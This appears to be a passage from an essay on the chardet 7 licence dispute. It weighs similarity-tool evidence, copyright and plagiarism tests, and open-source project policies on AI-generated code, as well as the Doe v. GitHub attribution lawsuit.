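Blanchard's main evidence comes from JPlag, a tool that universities use to catch students who copy programming assignments. JPlag first turns each program into a sequence of tokens that stand for its structural parts, such as the start of a loop, an assignment or a function call. It discards variable names, comments and spacing, so a copied loop produces the same tokens even if the student renames everything in it. It then looks for the longest runs of tokens that both programs share and ignores runs below a minimum length.

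If the shared runs contain *m* tokens in total, and the two programs have *a* and *b* tokens, the scores are

average similarity = 2*m* / (*a* + *b*)

maximum similarity = *m* / (the smaller of *a* and *b*).

Blanchard ran JPlag on each pair of successive versions, and on the oldest and newest. These are some of his results:

| Versions compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|
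| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 2.2.1 and 2.3.0 | 94.82% | 95.75% |
| 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 | 36.51% | 44.49% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

For 15 of the 17 pairs of older versions, the average similarity was between 81% and 99%. Between versions 6 and 7, JPlag found three shared runs, totaling 47 tokens. One was a block of import statements, which load other code. Another was standard code for setting up a command-line program. The third matched a list of language codes with a series of unrelated settings.

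The 0.04% average deserves less weight than it has received. Version 6 contains about 283,000 lines that a program generated from language statistics, and these enlarge the denominator of the average. The scores imply that version 7 has roughly 3,600 tokens and version 6 more than 200,000, so the average would have been only about 3% even if Blanchard had copied every token of version 7 from version 6. Similarly, from 5.2.0 to 6.0.0 the average fell to 3.30% although Blanchard had kept the detection code almost unchanged, while the maximum stayed at 80%. The 1.30% maximum for version 7 is the evidence against copying.

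A second tool, Copydetect, compares programs file by file using short fingerprints of the code. Its highest match was 59%, for a three-line file that nearly every Python program contains. It also found a 10% match between the old detector file and its replacement, including a table that pairs encoding names, such as "euc-kr" with "CP949". Blanchard says any programmer would arrive at this table independently. That may be true, and the table's contents may be facts that nobody owns, but the new program still seems to have got them from the old one. His log lists a table of encoding names among the things Claude's subagents took from the old detector file on 27 February.

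### What a low score cannot show

JPlag catches a copyist who renames variables, but not one who changes the structure. Corbet gives the example of translating chardet from Python into Lisp, which is structured very differently. A comparison tool would find little in common between the two versions, yet most people would agree that the translation came from the original. He adds that it is easy to ask a language model to reimplement a program in a different style.

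Pilgrim's 2006 version of chardet was a translation of Mozilla's program into another programming language. Nobody in the dispute doubts that it derived from Mozilla's, which is why it was under the LGPL. Yet a token comparison of the two programs would probably have found almost nothing in common, and Git credits Pilgrim with all 7,188 lines of version 1.0. Blanchard uses the same kind of count to show, correctly, that no line of Pilgrim's survives in version 7, but a line count could not have shown in 2006 that Pilgrim's program came from Mozilla's.

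There is also no similarity score below which a program stops being derived from another. Version 3.0.0 of chardet reorganised names and added some features, and its similarity to version 2.3.0 was 37%, although Blanchard regards both as the same LGPL program.

A low score therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that version 7 does not repeat the text or detailed structure of version 6. It leaves open whether Claude would have written the same program if chardet had never existed. Blanchard tries to answer this by comparing chardet 7 with three other detectors, from Mozilla, Google and IBM. All of them look for tell-tale opening bytes, discard encodings in which the bytes would be invalid, and rank the rest by statistics. He infers that everyone who works on the problem arrives at the same solution. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because IBM's detector drew on the same Mozilla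 research paper as chardet, and Claude was probably trained on all three. The detectors might share an approach because the problem calls for it or because they took it from a common source.

### Judging the process or the product

Pilgrim judges the rewrite by whether its makers had been exposed to the original, while Blanchard judges it by whether protected expression from the original survives in the new code. American copyright law requires a claimant to show both that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. George Harrison lost because he had heard "He's So Fine" and because his song was the same. Exposure alone would not have been enough, so Pilgrim's argument as he stated it is legally incomplete.

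For similarity between programs, courts commonly use the abstraction-filtration-comparison test, from a 1992 case between Computer Associates and Altai. It has three steps:

1. *Abstraction.* The court describes the original program at several levels, from its general purpose through its organisation down to individual lines of code.
2. *Filtration.* At each level it removes what copyright does not protect, such as ideas, standard techniques, facts, and anything that the task or the computer dictates.
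3. *Comparison.* It compares whatever is left with the second program.

Filtration removes chardet's purpose of guessing an encoding, the general strategy of eliminating candidates and scoring the rest, which other detectors share, and the facts about which encodings are equivalent. The program's particular organisation might survive. The old library starts dozens of detector objects, feeds the bytes to all of them in parallel, and lets each keep a running estimate of its confidence. Version 7 runs 12 stages in sequence, and each stage either gives an answer or shortens the list of candidates. Blanchard says that nothing protectable is left to compare after filtration. Chan-jo Jun, a German lawyer, had urged people to look past the wording to this kind of architecture. According to Blanchard, Jun accepts that a program with a genuinely new architecture could legally carry a new licence.

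Judging only the product is risky because someone who wants to strip a licence can keep asking a model to restructure the code until its similarity score is low enough. Transcripts of the work would reveal this, but the finished program would not. Judging only the process, however, is more flawed now than it was in 1982. Models have read nearly all public code, so a rule that exposure taints the result would condemn everything they write. The rule would also apply to people. Willison recalls a comment that it would be absurd to bar Blanchard from writing a character detector because he had volunteered to maintain one.

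Plagiarism depends more on how a work was made than copyright infringement does. Using something that the filtration step excludes, such as another person's method, can still be plagiarism.

### Where the experts came down

Richard Fontana, who helped write the GPL and LGPL, said in March that he currently saw no basis for concluding that chardet 7 had to carry the LGPL. Nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified copyrightable material in it from the earlier versions. Fontana added that he probably would not have chosen the MIT licence himself. Meeker thinks that Fontana is probably right about copyright, and that the dispute continued because it was also about what open-source communities expect of one another.

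Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, advised against rejecting AI-assisted programs on legal grounds if a check found low similarity to other works. Blanchard quotes Perens's description of AI as "a blender that mixes something close to the sum of human knowledge", whose output nobody could recognise as coming from one source. This is a fair description of much AI output, but it fits chardet less well, since Claude could explain chardet's inner workings on request and the whole task was to replace that library.

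In *AI And The Ship of Theseus*, Ronacher (2026) compares the rewrite with the puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced one by one. He argues that someone who throws away all the code and starts again has built a new ship, even if it behaves the same and carries the old name. Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, says he is biased because he has long wanted chardet under a different licence. He claims that Blanchard showed the model only the interface and the tests, but this is inconsistent with the log. He grants that having a model rewrite one's work and erase one's authorship probably doesn't feel great.

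A common objection to the rewrite is that the same method works on any program. A person could have a model describe a copyleft program, ask a fresh session to write a new one from the description, and publish it under any licence. Blanchard calls this concern legitimate but says the legal mechanism is old, since volunteers rewrote Unix as free software long before language models, and that AI has only made such rewrites easier. Corbet thinks the future of copyleft looks worse if this is allowed, and that the same technique could threaten every other software licence.

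No ruling has settled the chardet dispute. Corbet expected the licence change to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers, which would be expensive. On 22 March Blanchard changed the licence again, from MIT to 0BSD, which has no conditions. He wanted to avoid the question of whether anyone can own copyright in AI-generated code. chardet's changelog now lists version 7.0.0 as an 0BSD release, although it came out under the MIT licence. In July Anavi (2026) proposed recording the change "from MIT to 0BSD" in Yocto, a toolkit for building Linux systems, and another developer objected that the previous licence was clearly the LGPL.

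Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, wrote under the username bkuhn that he was leading an analysis of the case. He warned that it would take a long time and told commercial users of chardet to call their lawyers in the meantime.

### Whether Blanchard owed credit anyway

Even if Fontana is right and Blanchard broke no licence, he could still owe credit for what he took. Version 7 keeps the old library's name and public interface, and Claude used lists and settings from the old library's files. Most of those files were largely Blanchard's own work, but the interface and the general method go back to Pilgrim and Mozilla.

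On Helgesson and Eriksson's definition, using these things would be plagiarism only if Blanchard implied that they were his own, and he did not. He names Pilgrim and Mozilla, acknowledges that Claude knew the old design, and links to every transcript, which is far more than most authors who use a chatbot disclose. But his summary calls version 7 "an independent work, not a derivative". That may be accurate about copyright, but a reader who saw only that sentence would be misled about where the program came from. A line or two in the documentation would correct this by saying that Pilgrim wrote the first chardet from Mozilla's detector and that Claude wrote version 7 to Blanchard's design. QEMU's rule for abandoned patches calls for about as much disclosure.

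Such a note would also correct the record of Blanchard's own contribution. Git attributes all 3,931 lines of version 7 to him, but he says that he did not write the code by hand.

Many critics thought Blanchard's real mistake was keeping the name. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that independently written code should have its own identity, and that the value lay in people's trust in the name chardet, which was not Blanchard's to relicense. Corbet agrees that a new module named something like "detectchar" would have drawn fewer objections. Blanchard replies that chardet has more than 130 million downloads a month, and that most of those users would never have received the faster version under a new name. Meeker adds that after so many years of maintaining chardet, Blanchard may have as much claim to the name as anyone.

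The critics have a point about trust, because users who update a library expect the old one with improvements. But a new name would have been worse for crediting the earlier work. A program called "Detectchar" would have looked original, and few users would have guessed that the model used to write it contained detailed information about chardet's design. With the old name, users can at least see which earlier work to look at.

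The dispute also shows that credit in programming depends heavily on licences. Under the LGPL and the MIT licence, people who redistributed chardet had to keep the authors' notices. 0BSD doesn't require this, so anyone can now copy version 7 and drop Blanchard's name as well.

In a later case, people did hide their source. Asahi Linux, a project that makes Linux run on Apple's computers, announced in November 2026 that it was moving its code from the MIT licence to the GPL. According to Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026), the project had found people publishing its unfinished code without attribution, or rewriting it with a language model to hide where it came from. Publishing a substantial portion of the code without its notice breaks the MIT licence, although the project's announcement describes both practices as explicitly allowed. The rewritten code is a harder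 case, because if it contains nothing that copyright protects, neither the MIT licence nor the GPL applies to it, and the Asahi developers are in the same legal position as Pilgrim. The two cases are very different as plagiarism, because the people who rewrote Asahi's code used a model to conceal a source they knew, while Blanchard told everyone which program he was replacing.

### Projects that refuse code of uncertain origin

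Most open-source projects can't investigate every contribution as thoroughly as people investigated chardet, so many rely on the contributor's word. QEMU and others require each contributor to sign the Developer's Certificate of Origin. The contributor certifies that they wrote the code and have the right to submit it, that they based it on earlier work which to the best of their knowledge has a suitable licence, or that they received it from someone who certified one of these.

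A person who submits a chatbot's code has trouble with all three. QEMU's guide used to say that it was unclear how a contributor could honestly certify the output of an AI model trained on data under many different licences. The project therefore declined any contribution it believed to contain AI-generated code.

NetBSD, a free operating system, reached a similar position by extending an existing rule. *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024) placed the new policy under NetBSD's rule against "tainted" code. A developer who wants to add somebody else's code must ask the author whether they wrote all of it and whether they copied any. A chatbot cannot answer these questions reliably, and under the rule, its code is presumed to be tainted. Tom's Hardware's *Linux distros ban 'tainted' AI-generated code* reported that Gentoo, a version of Linux, restricted AI-written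 contributions at about the same time. Asahi Linux forbids them entirely, partly because of the copyrighted text in the models' training data.

Several projects have since relaxed their rules. In May, Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*, proposed that QEMU accept AI-written tests, documentation, mechanical changes, and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. He argued that projects which accept AI code had not run into serious legal trouble, and that QEMU could easily remove a small fix if someone later recognised it as copied, but could not easily remove core code that other parts depend on. He still considered accidental copying a danger and did not think careful reviewers could catch it.

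Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, supported most of this but objected to letting individual maintainers make exceptions. He argued that if the aim is to limit the damage from tainted code, the whole project should follow the same rule. Michael Tsirkin answered that a maintainer might recognise code so specific to QEMU that it could hardly have been copied from another program. This is roughly the reverse of the test for common idioms, which treats code as belonging to nobody because everyone writes it.

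In December 2026 QEMU replaced its ban on AI-generated code, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026). Contributors may now submit such code if they mark it with an "AI-used-for:" label and take responsibility for it. The permission does not yet cover large changes, on which the developers had not agreed. Contributors must write their own messages to the maintainers, though they may use AI to correct the grammar.

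Other projects have also relaxed their rules on AI code. Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) reports that Libreboot, a free replacement for the software that starts a computer, dropped its total ban in November in favor of a policy of keeping AI code to a minimum. The Linux kernel developers went further in October and stopped requiring people to declare that they had used a model, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026).

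Software Freedom Conservancy's *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* takes the opposite view of disclosure, calling it a moral imperative. It asks contributors to name the system and its version and to archive their prompts and notes with the code. It also separates what a model learned in training, where the legal position is undecided, from what the user gives it. If a user gives a model a copyleft program and asks for changes, the changes must carry that program's licence. By that standard, the files Claude opened during the rewrite matter more than what it learned in training.

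QEMU's label and a kernel contributor's signature both deal with responsibility, and neither credits an earlier programmer. A reviewer who sees "AI-used-for: code" has reason to be careful, but if the model reproduced somebody's sorting routine, the label doesn't identify who wrote it. An archived conversation would help more, because a later investigator could at least see whether the contributor had pasted the routine in.

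### Doe v. GitHub

*Doe v. GitHub*, a lawsuit over missing credit lines, has been before the American courts since 2022. GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code. Its owner, Microsoft, worked with OpenAI on Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. The anonymous programmers who sued complain that the companies trained Copilot and a related model, Codex, on their public code, and that the tools produce such code without the authors' names and licence terms. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* records that Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the other claims.

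The claim relevant to credit relies on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. That section forbids people to remove copyright information, such as an author's name or licence terms, when they know or should know that this will help someone infringe copyright. In June 2024 Tigar dismissed this claim too, ruling that the law covers only copies identical to the original. He then allowed the programmers to appeal on that question before the rest of the case went ahead, as Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains.

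On Tigar's reading, a programmer may have a claim under this section if Copilot reproduces their function exactly but omits the notice above it, but not if Copilot changes the variable names and the order of two steps. JPlag would still flag the altered function. The programmers argue that the law does not require copies to be identical. The digital-rights groups EFF and Public Knowledge (2025) urged the appeals court not to read a new right of attribution into the statute.

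*Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies* (Miller and Robertson, 2026) reports that the court heard the case in San Francisco on 11 February 2026 and that the programmers faced a sceptical panel. In May, *Doe 1 v. Github*, on the tracking site ChatGPT Is Eating the World, still listed the opinion as pending. A ruling for the programmers would help those whose code comes out nearly intact but without the notice. It would do little for Pilgrim, whose notice disappeared along with all of his code, or for a programmer whose method is rewritten in entirely new lines in someone else's program.
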